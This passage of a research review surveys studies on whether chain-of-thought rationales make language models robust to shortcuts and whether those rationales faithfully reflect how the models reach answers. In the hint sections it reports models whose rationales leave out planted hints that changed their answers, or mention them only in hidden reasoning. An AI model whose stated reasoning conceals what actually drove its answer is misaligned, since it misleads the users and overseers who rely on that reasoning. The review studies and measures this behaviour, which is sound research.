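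On inference, rationales helped most when there was little training data. With 1,000 examples, they raised the accuracy of BART-large, one of the larger models, from 73.8% to 75.9% on hard questions and from 84.6% to 85.7% on the whole test. With more data, rationales lowered at least some measures of robustness for most of the models.

The results on CommonsenseQA were weaker. The table shows how rationales changed accuracy, in points, after training on 1,000 examples. The gap in the last column is accuracy on easy questions minus accuracy on hard ones, so a negative change suggests less reliance on shortcuts.

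| Model | Whole test, answers only | Change with rationales | Hard questions, answers only | Change with rationales | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 32.4% | 0.0 | 33.6% | +1.4 | −2.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 30.6% | +2.3 | 29.2% | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| BART-large | 48.3% | +2.2 | 49.0% | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| T5-large | 60.4% | +1.2 | 61.5% | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Average | 42.9% | +1.4 | 43.3% | +1.6 | about 0 |

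Rationales raised accuracy by about as much on the hard questions as on the whole test, and the average gap did not change. This looks like a small general improvement rather than protection from shortcuts. The changes on hard questions were also only 0.6 to 2.2 times their standard errors. Ross and colleagues conclude that rationales did not notably improve robustness on CommonsenseQA, even with little data. With all 7,598 examples, rationales tended to reduce robustness in the smaller models and in both T5 models, while BART-large and GPT-2 large generally still gained.

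CommonsenseQA may not have contained a strong enough shortcut for this test. The search flagged only 43 words, compared with 3,496 in the inference data, and a threshold of 2 flags about 2% of words by chance. Choosing the option that the flagged words point to would be right on 82 of the 454 easy and hard questions (18%), about the same as guessing among five options. When trained only on answers, three of the four models in the table did slightly better on the hard questions than on the whole test. Ross and colleagues suspect that the lack of shortcuts explains the mixed results. Their study is therefore weak evidence that rationales fail to protect against a strong shortcut in commonsense data.

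It isn't clear why more data reversed the benefit on inference. Rationales may add useful facts when the model has few examples, but add little when it can learn the task from thousands of answers. Learning to write rationales may also compete with learning to answer. Ross and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation for the benefit with little data, that writing any extra text prevents overfitting. When they attached rationales to the wrong inference examples, BART-large's accuracy on hard questions fell by 2.5 points instead of rising by 2.0.

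The content of the rationales mattered on CommonsenseQA too. On average over the four models, facts supporting the right option raised accuracy on hard questions by 1.6 points, facts against the wrong options lowered it by 1.7, and a paragraph combining both raised it by 0.6. It is a little surprising that facts against the wrong options didn't help, because answering these questions requires comparing the options. These facts are longer than the supporting ones, but shortening them did not remove the loss in BART-large's overall accuracy. Ross and colleagues suggest that a rationale helps more when its subject is closer to the right answer.

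### Larger gains on adversarial inference sets

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* They also tested models on natural language inference, not commonsense questions. Although the title refers to prompting, they trained the models to give a label and then an explanation, as in "No it is neutral because", followed by the reason.

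The table shows accuracy for two of their models, T5-3B (three billion parameters) and T0 (11 billion). SNLI is the ordinary test. SNLI Hard keeps only the SNLI questions that a model could not answer from the second sentence alone. People wrote the Adversarial NLI questions to make an existing model answer wrongly. HANS tests whether a model treats one sentence as following from another because they share words. For example, "The boy near the girls laughed" does not imply "The girls laughed".

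| Test | T5-3B, label only | T5-3B, with explanations | T0, label only | T0, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.7% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| SNLI Hard | 84.0% | 89.7% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | 57.9% | 74.8% | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| SNLI with edits that change the label | 79.3% | 88.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| HANS, shared run of words | 46.3% | 30.3% | 20.5% | 37.9% |
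| HANS, shared clause or phrase | 38.6% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 53.9% |

The gains on Adversarial NLI are too large to dismiss, and smaller models gained there too. It is less clear whether the gains come from models relying less on shortcuts. T5-3B's drop between SNLI and SNLI Hard shrank from 7.7 to 5.4 points, but its error rate roughly doubled between the two sets with either kind of training. On HANS, the most direct test of a known shortcut, explanations helped T0 and badly hurt T5-3B. Ross and colleagues also found that rationales lowered T5 models' HANS scores at every amount of training data.

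Kavumba and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly by hiding the first sentence, which makes the task impossible to solve properly. A T0 model trained on labels alone still scored 63.7%, so it must have used cues in the second sentence. The model trained with explanations scored 33.1%, the same as guessing. This is their best evidence that explanations discourage shortcuts, although the low score may be partly due to asking the model to explain a relation to a sentence it never saw.

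Two other checks are less convincing. When random words replaced the explanations in training, T0's accuracy fell to 0%. Guessing would still be right a third of the time, so T0 had probably stopped producing readable labels, rather than just losing the benefit of good explanations. The paper also reports that explanations almost eliminate the statistical association between words and labels in the training data. But adding an explanation doesn't change which label belongs to which sentence, so the drop probably comes from how the longer outputs were counted and is weak evidence of what the model learned.

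### PINTO: one model writes, another answers

In both of these studies, one model has to learn to answer and to explain. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) divides the work between two models. The first, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters and receives no further training, so it can't learn shortcuts from the new dataset. The second, T5-base, has 220 million parameters and learns to choose an answer using the text the first model generates.

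1. GPT-NeoX sees the question, its options and seven solved examples. It writes a separate rationale for each option without knowing which is right. For a question about where to put leftover cake, it writes that a refrigerator stores food and that an oven bakes cakes.
2. T5-base reads the question, the options and one rationale at a time, and scores the corresponding option by how probable its words are. For option $a_i$ with rationale $r_i$, the score is the average log probability of the option's words. The option with the highest score wins.
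3. In training, T5-base also sees corrupted rationales. Half the time it can't see the rationale at all, and otherwise random words replace 30% of the text. In these cases, the training target is less certain about the right answer.

The third step uses what they call a counterfactual loss. With $A$ the set of options, $q$ the question, $a^*$ the right option, $R$ the original rationales and $R'$ the corrupted ones, the full loss is

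$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(a^* \mid q,A,R) \;-\; \sum_{a_i \in A} Q'(a_i)\,\log P(a_i \mid q,A,R'),$$

$$Q'(a_i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a^*] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}.$$

For Lena's four options and an ε of 0.4, the target with corrupted rationales would be 70% for the bathtub and 10% for each other place. The loss therefore penalizes the model for being too confident without a sound rationale. But the model still gets a lower loss by favoring the bathtub, so this training discourages reliance on shortcuts without preventing it.

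The method assumes that a sound rationale for a wrong option is hard for GPT-NeoX to generate, but this isn't always true. When asked whether every astronaut has survived their space journey, GPT-NeoX supported "yes" by writing that astronauts have died in space. That is a strong reason to answer "no", and T5-base has to detect the mismatch.

The next table compares T5-base without rationales, the same model with rationales but no counterfactual loss, and the full method. Each figure is the average of four runs. In the transfer rows, the model answers questions from a dataset it never trained on.

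| Trained on | Tested on | No rationales | Rationales, standard loss | PINTO | PINTO's gain over no rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA | 58.68% | 59.48% | 61.67% | 2.99 |
| CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | 32.05% | 31.05% | 34.90% | 2.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | QASC | 39.17% | 40.04% | 42.25% | 3.08 |
| OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | 55.85% | 56.65% | 58.85% | 3.00 |
| OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | 24.87% | 25.37% | 27.66% | 2.79 |
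| QASC | QASC | 35.58% | 37.50% | 37.82% | 2.24 |
| QASC | CommonsenseQA | 45.74% | 47.71% | 48.03% | 2.29 |
| QASC | OpenBookQA | 34.90% | 34.50% | 35.75% | 0.85 |
| StrategyQA | StrategyQA | 58.12% | 57.11% | 60.87% | 2.75 |

PINTO beat the model without rationales in every row, though its lead on StrategyQA is uncertain because the runs varied by over 2.5 points. Wang, Chan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to faithful use of the rationales. However, when trained on CommonsenseQA, PINTO had almost the same advantage on that dataset as on the two unfamiliar ones. The rationales improved accuracy generally but barely changed how much accuracy was lost on unfamiliar datasets, and a claim of robustness requires a smaller loss. The size of that loss is also hard to interpret, since models trained on CommonsenseQA did better on QASC than models trained on QASC.

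The standard-loss column helps separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the training method. Over the five transfers, rationales alone added an average of 0.4 points, and the counterfactual loss added another 2.0. With RoBERTa-large, a stronger answering model, rationales alone added 2.2 points and the counterfactual loss added 1.5. So rationales can help by themselves, but perhaps only when the answering model is good enough to use them.

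Training a single small model to write its rationale before answering worked much worse. T5-base, trained on rationales and answers produced by GPT-NeoX, scored 52.0% on CommonsenseQA, almost 7 points lower than when trained on answers alone. It scored 55.8% when it gave the answer first. However, GPT-NeoX was a poor teacher, scoring only 38.4% itself with rationale prompting.

### How much PINTO relies on its rationales

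On CommonsenseQA, the counterfactual loss raised the leakage-adjusted simulatability score from 18.8 to 24.2, meaning PINTO's rationales better helped an observer predict its answers. Corrupting the rationale only by replacing words gave a score of 22.5, while only hiding it gave 17.4, lower than with no counterfactual loss. On OpenBookQA, a competing method that randomly removed the question during training scored slightly higher than PINTO.

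To test whether the model relies on rationales, Wang, Chan and colleagues had GPT-NeoX write them for a random question while keeping the original options. T5-base then answered with these mismatched rationales. A larger drop in accuracy is better here because it shows that the model uses the rationale. PINTO's accuracy dropped by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 with the standard training loss.

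PINTO therefore relied on its rationales only slightly more than the same pair of models did without the counterfactual loss. When given rationales for the wrong questions, it still got about 59% of CommonsenseQA right, slightly more than T5-base scored without rationales. A mismatched rationale might still contain a useful fact about an option, such as that refrigerators store food. Even so, most of PINTO's correct answers did not depend on a rationale for the right question, so a reader who took the rationale as the reason for each answer would often be misled.

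### Accuracy and confidence after training with rationales

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B to give a rationale before its answer, as in chain-of-thought prompting, and compared this with training on answers alone. For each of 18 datasets, they had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 examples and kept only those that led to the right answer. Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the datasets, including WinoGrande. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets and also helped on ARC, a set of school-science questions.

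On WinoGrande and two other datasets, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless markers of the same length, and the loss disappeared. The harm must therefore have come from the content of the rationales rather than the extra text. They also examined 100 questions that the model trained on answers got right and the model trained with rationales got wrong. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and restated the problem in 23. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two. In one WinoGrande question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because someone wakes up late. The model trained with rationales wrote that this must be the other person and answered "Hunter". The rationale matches the answer, but this doesn't show whether the rationale caused the mistake or justified it.

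Zhu and colleagues measured reliability as *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They used self-consistency with ten samples and took the winning answer's share of the votes as the confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. On the harder of the two ARC sets, training on answers alone raised the error from 0.06 to 0.31, while the model trained with rationales had an error of 0.10. Calibration was better with rationales than without on 12 of the 18 datasets.

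Calibration mostly improved where accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.97 across datasets. This may be partly arithmetic. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten on every question, its confidence is always 100% and its calibration error equals its error rate, so any gain in accuracy reduces both. Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, because rationales helped most on datasets where training on answers gave low accuracy, but low initial accuracy also leaves more room to improve. Neither result shows whether the model would keep its answer if the question were changed.

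### From training to prompting

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on the 18 datasets, using prompts without training. Rationales again lowered accuracy on some datasets and improved calibration on most, which suggests that the mixed results are not specific to training. However, the gain in accuracy correlated less strongly with dataset difficulty for prompting (0.60) than for training (0.93), with difficulty measured by LLaMA's accuracy after training on answers alone. A rule fitted to the training results would therefore be a poor guide to when a rationale prompt will help.

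The studies by Ross and Kavumba are further from ordinary prompting because their models answer before they explain. Any benefit must therefore come from training on explanations, which a user doesn't provide by adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. The losses don't apply directly to prompting either, since a prompt can't make a model learn the task less well.

A prompt could also make a model less likely to use a shortcut on a given question, but it can't remove the shortcut from the model's weights. To test this effect, a researcher could train a model on commonsense questions with a planted cue, such as a word that occurs mostly in right answers, then stop training and compare direct and rationale prompts on questions where the cue points to a wrong option. If rationales reduced errors more on these questions than on ordinary ones, that would be evidence that writing reasons makes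 a fixed model less likely to use a shortcut it has learned.

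## Experiments that test whether the answer depends on the rationale

One way to test whether a model uses its rationale is to edit the rationale and see whether the answer changes. Results from these edits suggest that models often don't need the rationale to answer an easy commonsense question. Another way is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that Lena should dry her umbrella on the bed. If the model switches its answer to the bed, its rationale should mention the professor. Experiments with planted hints show that rationales often leave out something that changed the answer. It is harder to conclude from either result that a particular rationale is unfaithful.

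### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the edits that most later studies build on. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice datasets. The assistant wrote 100 rationales for each question, mostly three to six sentences long. A second prompt then asked for the most likely answer, and the team compared the probabilities of the options. They edited the rationales in four ways:

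- **Truncation:** They cut the rationale after each sentence, or removed it altogether, and asked for the answer.
- **Inserted mistake:** Another model rewrote one sentence to make it wrong. The assistant then wrote the rest of the rationale afresh and answered.
- **Paraphrase:** A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the rationale, and the assistant wrote the rest.
- **Filler:** A row of dots replaced the rationale.

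Truncating a rationale and inserting mistakes into it both test whether it is *post-hoc*, meaning that the model wrote it when its answer was already settled. The paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. The filler test checks whether a longer text helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers.

The table shows results for the four datasets closest to everyday knowledge and two on logic and algebra. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the team cut or edited the rationale.

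| Dataset | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Changed by truncation | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |

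Across these six datasets, the better the assistant did without a rationale, the less its answers depended on one. On OpenBookQA, a partial rationale led to the same answer as the full one about 93% of the time. On HellaSwag, the rationale had more influence on the answer but lowered accuracy by almost five points. A rationale that fails to improve accuracy may therefore still have affected the answer.

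Inserting mistakes changed more answers than truncation did on every dataset, but the comparison is not quite fair. The assistant regenerated the rest of the rationale with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed even without a mistake. The scores include these changes.

Replacing the rationale with dots did not improve accuracy on any dataset and slightly lowered it on OpenBookQA. Paraphrasing the rationale made little difference on almost all datasets. Lanham and colleagues conclude that neither extra computation alone nor information hidden in the wording explains why rationales help. On HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, however, rationales improved accuracy little or not at all.

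They also found that, on seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Their explanation is that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the rationale. Researchers still use all four tests, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares languages.

### When the last sentence states the answer

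Most rationales end with the answer, which makes the results of any test that edits them hard to interpret. Suppose the rationale for the question about Lena's umbrella has three steps: wet umbrellas drip, bathtubs drain, so the answer is the bathtub. If an experimenter corrupts the middle step and leaves the last one alone, the model can copy "the bathtub" from the last step. If the experimenter changes the last step to "the wardrobe", the model may copy that instead. The first result suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the rationale and the second suggests that it does, but copying from the last step explains both.

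Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether the answer depends on the rationale, using 150 commonsense items about social life, time, space, causes and hypothetical changes. The experiment gave Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, ready-made rationales and asked it for the final answer.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete rationale | 82% |
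| Rationale with the step before the last corrupted | 83% |
| Rationale without its last step | 35% |
| Rationale with a neutral sentence as its last step | 32% |
| Rationale with the last step corrupted | 29% |
| Sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer | 10% |
| No rationale | 9% |

Corrupting the last step of the rationale, which states the answer, lowered the score by 53 points, but corrupting the step before it did not lower it. When sound reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the model repeated the wrong answer 76% of the time.

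Larger experiments with arithmetic problems showed the same pattern. The 3B model scored 95% when the reasoning was faulty but the final line was correct, and 40% when the reasoning was correct but the final line was wrong. Corrupting the last third of the rationales lowered scores by 76 points when they included the final line, and by 4 points when Garcia removed it.

Garcia concludes that such tests mainly detect where a rationale states its answer. This is a serious problem for studies that edit one step and keep the rest, because an intact conclusion can hide any reliance on the edited step. It affects the results of Lanham and colleagues differently, because their assistant rewrote everything after the mistake, so an early mistake was not followed by an intact conclusion. Garcia presents one of the arithmetic experiments as a replication of their method, but that experiment keeps the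 later steps. Lanham and colleagues also chose not to paraphrase whole rationales, because they had noticed that the assistant almost always named its answer near the end.

However, their scores include edits to the last sentence, and some of those answers may have changed only because the assistant copied a new conclusion. If so, the scores overstate how much the assistant used its reasoning. The low scores for OpenBookQA and ARC would then be even lower, which would still support the finding that easy questions need little reasoning. The high scores for algebra are more doubtful.

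In the commonsense experiment, the 83% and 82% scores differ by only one or two answers out of 150. If corrupting the step before the last switched a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a real loss of a few points. Garcia also corrupted only one reasoning step at a time, and the model may have relied on the others. Without the last step it still scored 35%, far above the 9% it reached with no rationale, so the remaining steps did help.

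A score of 9% is surprisingly low for everyday questions. It suggests that the model had to produce answers such as "grateful" or "the fire grows" without a list of options. The last step may then have supplied the expected wording as well as the conclusion. Without that step, a model that reasons its way to "thankful" instead of "grateful" could be marked wrong. If the model had options to choose from, as in CommonsenseQA, removing the last step might lower the score less.

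The effect also depends on model size. A 7B model repeated the wrong final answer on 66% of the commonsense items, slightly less than the 3B model. On arithmetic, the rate was 30% for the 14B Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. Garcia did not test commonsense questions on models above 7B, so the effect may be weak or absent in the large models people now use.

### Answers before and after the rationale

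Researchers can avoid editing the rationale by asking the model for its answer before it writes anything. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight models on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and several harder datasets. It also measured the probability of the eventual answer after each step of the rationale. A steady probability suggests that the rationale justifies a choice the model had already made.

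Averaged over all the datasets, ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases, reasoning models in 24%, and *distilled* models in 65%. Distilled models are trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. The instruction-tuned models' probabilities stayed mostly flat except on the hardest questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that these models' rationales are largely post-hoc, while distilled models depend on theirs.

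The accuracy figures support the conclusion about ordinary models on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87% without a rationale and 86% with one. On StrategyQA, however, its accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. At least 9% of its answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, a minority that a fairly flat average probability curve can hide.

The CommonsenseQA results for the three distilled models are doubtful. Without a rationale, the models scored 19% or 20%, about what guessing among five options would give. But one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 79% and 86% without a rationale on two sets of law-school admission questions. It is more likely that the method failed to get a real first answer from this model on CommonsenseQA than that the model had to guess. If so, many of the apparent changes of answer were changes from no usable answer to a first answer.

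The distilled models' probabilities also tended to jump near the end of the rationale, often on the final step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole rationale was necessary. Garcia's results suggest that the final step may instead just state the answer.

Even so, commonsense questions look different from arithmetic. An ordinary model has the answer to most CommonsenseQA questions before it starts to write, but it has to work towards the answer to an arithmetic problem. When Garcia stopped the 3B model after the first step of its own arithmetic rationales, the model could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers it would eventually reach.

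### Task difficulty and inserted errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided the problem of the intact conclusion by deleting everything after the edited step, so the model had to continue from the error in the same reply. They started from rationales that had led to correct answers and edited each one at several points. Some edits changed a number, and others reversed a conclusion or confidently asserted a wrong answer. They sorted 21,238 continuations by Google's Gemma-2-9B into three outcomes.

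| Dataset | Gemma's original accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

None of these is a commonsense dataset. Errors led to wrong answers more often on datasets that were harder for Gemma, and Jia and Mu argue that difficulty determines whether a rationale constrains the answer. The kinds of edit differed between arithmetic and the other tasks, but this doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the same five edits led to wrong answers 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. Within MMLU, the rate of wrong answers after these edits ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

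Part of the effect could come from disruption, since any odd sentence might lead Gemma to a mistake on a question it only just answers correctly, whatever the sentence claims. Jia and Mu found that wrong continuations reused more words from the inserted error than continuations that ignored it, which suggests that Gemma often followed the error. But when people checked a group of BIG-Bench Hard cases that an automatic rule had labelled as following the error, they judged that Gemma had ignored it in 40%. Replacing the step with a harmless sentence would show how many answers go wrong from disruption alone.

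If the pattern holds for everyday questions, answers on StrategyQA should depend on the rationale more than answers on CommonsenseQA, which is easier for most models. The results of Lanham and colleagues fit this, since of the four datasets nearest to common sense, HellaSwag was both the hardest and the most sensitive to edits. But nobody has shown the pattern with this method on a commonsense dataset.

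The arithmetic row also shows that a model can need to write a rationale without following every step in it. Rationales greatly improve arithmetic, yet Gemma recovered from almost every inserted error. It could recompute the incorrect step from the question and the earlier steps, and then continue.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 recent models, with CommonsenseQA as one of six tasks. The other five cover sentiment, arithmetic, news topics, medicine and school science. They call an answer *rigid* if it stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning. *Necessity* is how often removing one sentence changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is how often one sentence alone leads to the original answer. They combine these in one score:

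$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

A high necessity score is supposed to mean that the model needs its steps together. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% or less on all six tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Ultra scored 69% on CommonsenseQA but only 6% on sentiment. OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 74% and 88% on every task except medicine. Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

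On sentiment, where the answer is positive or negative, one sentence alone led o4-mini to its original answer 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On CommonsenseQA, the figure was at most 2%, compared with about 20% for guessing. A model with too little information should still reach the original answer sometimes, so many of these trials probably produced no readable answer. If the scoring counted such failures as changed answers, it would also inflate necessity.

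In some cases, other models' low necessity may mean only that the remaining sentences support the answer well enough. For Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 on arithmetic, removing a sentence changed the answer about 1% of the time, although writing a rationale raised accuracy by 94 points. Basu and Chakraborty call this *scaffolding* and say that the particular steps don't matter, but overlapping steps could produce the same figures.

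Sufficiency tests have a similar problem when the model can answer from the question alone, because almost any sentence placed beside the question will seem sufficient. Garcia recommends measuring accuracy without a rationale before interpreting the effect of any edit to one, and this check matters more for CommonsenseQA than for most datasets.

The kind of question can also change how much individual sentences matter. On invented film reviews with a single cue, removing a sentence changed the answers of Claude, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B 3% to 18% of the time. On reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it changed them 28% to 35% of the time. Commonsense questions with two plausible options might show the same effect, though the experiment tested only sentiment and arithmetic. Asking DeepSeek to explain why each step was necessary raised necessity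 on sentiment only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Planted hints that the rationale leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rationales mention a biasing feature added to the prompt. According to Lanham and colleagues, the worked examples were biased, and the model's answers followed the bias while its rationales gave other reasons. For instance, if the right option is (A) in every worked example, a model may choose (A), the wardrobe, for Lena's umbrella and write that umbrellas belong with coats. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, so the result is not specifically about common sense.

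Hint tests avoid a problem with edited rationales because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer. If the model answers "bathtub" without the hint and "bed" with it, the hint very probably caused the change, and a rationale that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause.

The table's CommonsenseQA figures come from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who used two kinds of hint. One is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option, which is chosen at random. The other is a block of technical data before the question, with a field that gives the answer. The table shows how often the rationale mentioned using the hint when the model had switched to the hinted option, adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

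| Model | Type | Hint in technical data | Professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | instruction-tuned | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction-tuned | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 68% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 72% | 42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled | 2% | 42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled | 41% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled | 7% | 34% |

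The instruction-tuned models' rationales almost never mentioned using a hint. The reasoning models' rationales did so much more often, but they still left out the professor's opinion more than half the time. They mentioned using the technical data more often than the opinion, although Lewis-Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite based on earlier work. Perhaps reasoning models treat a field marked "answer" as the official solution and so cite it openly.

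The test is strict because a rationale fails if it mentions the professor's opinion without saying that the opinion affected the choice. This makes sense for a test of causes, but a reader of such a rationale would still know that the hint was there. The table also doesn't show how many answers each hint changed. Since most of these models do well on CommonsenseQA, a random hint may have changed few answers, which would make some percentages imprecise.

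A larger study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 academic questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Across six kinds of hint, the rate at which models admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for hints that expressed someone's opinion was 53.9%, well below the average, but this figure is particularly uncertain because results varied most between scoring methods for these hints.

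A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning before the answer, but in only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Brevity might explain some of the gap, since an answer text is usually a short summary. Either way, a user who reads only the answer text will often not learn about the hint.

Young also cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend on whether the hint helps. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The hints in the CommonsenseQA experiment were mostly wrong, so its results may be a poor guide to how openly models acknowledge helpful hints.

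A rationale can omit what prompted the model's reasoning and still give a real reason for its answer. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to think about the bed, notice that it has a washable cover, and choose it for that reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes rationales that omitted a hint and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, this test counts the rationale as faithful, even though the hint test counts it as unfaithful. The results don't conflict, because the first test checks whether the rationale affected the answer and the hint test checks whether it mentioned a known cause.

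Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a rationale can steer the answer without revealing an important cause of it. In two of the distilled models, the probability of the hinted option rose as the model wrote a rationale that never mentioned using the hint. They also found that a rationale can reveal the cause without steering the answer. In the reasoning models, the probability of the hinted option was high from the start and stayed fairly steady, even when the rationale mentioned using the hint.

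### What an unchanged answer can mean

When a model's answer stays the same after its rationale is edited, researchers often infer that the rationale is unfaithful. Suppose a researcher changes the rationale to say that bathtubs don't drain, and the model still picks the bathtub. The table lists five possible reasons the answer didn't change.

| Why the model still picks the bathtub | Does the original rationale explain the choice? | What would help to find out |
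|---|---|---|
| It associates "wet" with "bathtub" and ignores the rationale | No | Reword the question to remove the association |
| It used the fact about drainage before it wrote anything | Yes, although the text had no effect | Make the model forget the fact |
| It had both the association and the fact, and either was enough | Partly | Remove each one, then both |
| It noticed the false statement and corrected it | Probably | Read what it writes after the edit |
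| It copied the answer from an unedited last sentence | Unclear | Remove that sentence |

Only the association in the first row makes the rationale clearly unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a post-hoc rationale could still be faithful, though they see no strong reason to assume it is. Similarly, a person who decides quickly and explains the decision afterwards may still give the true reason.

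Some evidence suggests that models reach answers by two routes at once. Jia and Mu cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who identified parallel pathways inside a model. Some led directly to the answer while others went through the written steps, and they merged in the later layers. If either route is enough on its own, blocking the written one won't change the answer, even if the model normally uses both. This seems especially likely for CommonsenseQA, where models usually have the right answer before they write the rationale.

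Self-correction is harder to measure than the table of outcomes for Gemma suggests. A language model sorted most of the continuations, and its labels depended heavily on its instructions. Among continuations that did not end in a wrong answer, the share labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, but their final labels matched the published ones only 76.0% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the published label was self-correction and the human label was silently ignoring the error, so Gemma probably corrected itself openly less often than the 36.3% reported for MMLU. The finding about difficulty is more reliable because the share of wrong answers did not depend on the instructions.

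If the model openly corrects a false step, for example by writing "but bathtubs do have drains" and then picking the bathtub, that is good evidence that it processed the step. The corrected rationale may well have determined the answer. A test that records only the final letter will count this the same as ignoring the rationale.

Deleting "bathtubs drain" from the rationale leaves the fact in the model's weights, where the model can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to get around this problem in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. According to Basu and Chakraborty, they change the weights so that the model unlearns an individual step. If the answer then changes, the model probably used that knowledge, whether or not it needed the written sentence. Unlike edits to the text, this method can detect a rationale that is post-hoc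 but true. However, it requires access to the weights. Forgetting that bathtubs drain might also damage other knowledge about bathtubs, so the experimenter must check that the model still answers related questions correctly.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also provides evidence against treating an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. When the model already had a strong belief about the question, adding a rationale usually did not change its answer, but unfaithful rationales were more common when its belief was weak. If an unchanged answer were a good sign of unfaithfulness, unfaithful rationales should have been common on the same questions as unchanged answers.

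It is also unsafe to infer from a changed answer that the rationale is faithful. Garcia's model changed its answer when the last line changed, regardless of the reasoning before it. An unchanged answer does show that the model could reach the same answer without the text that was edited. This still matters to users, because pointing out a mistake in the rationale might not correct the answer.

### The same result as robustness and as unfaithfulness

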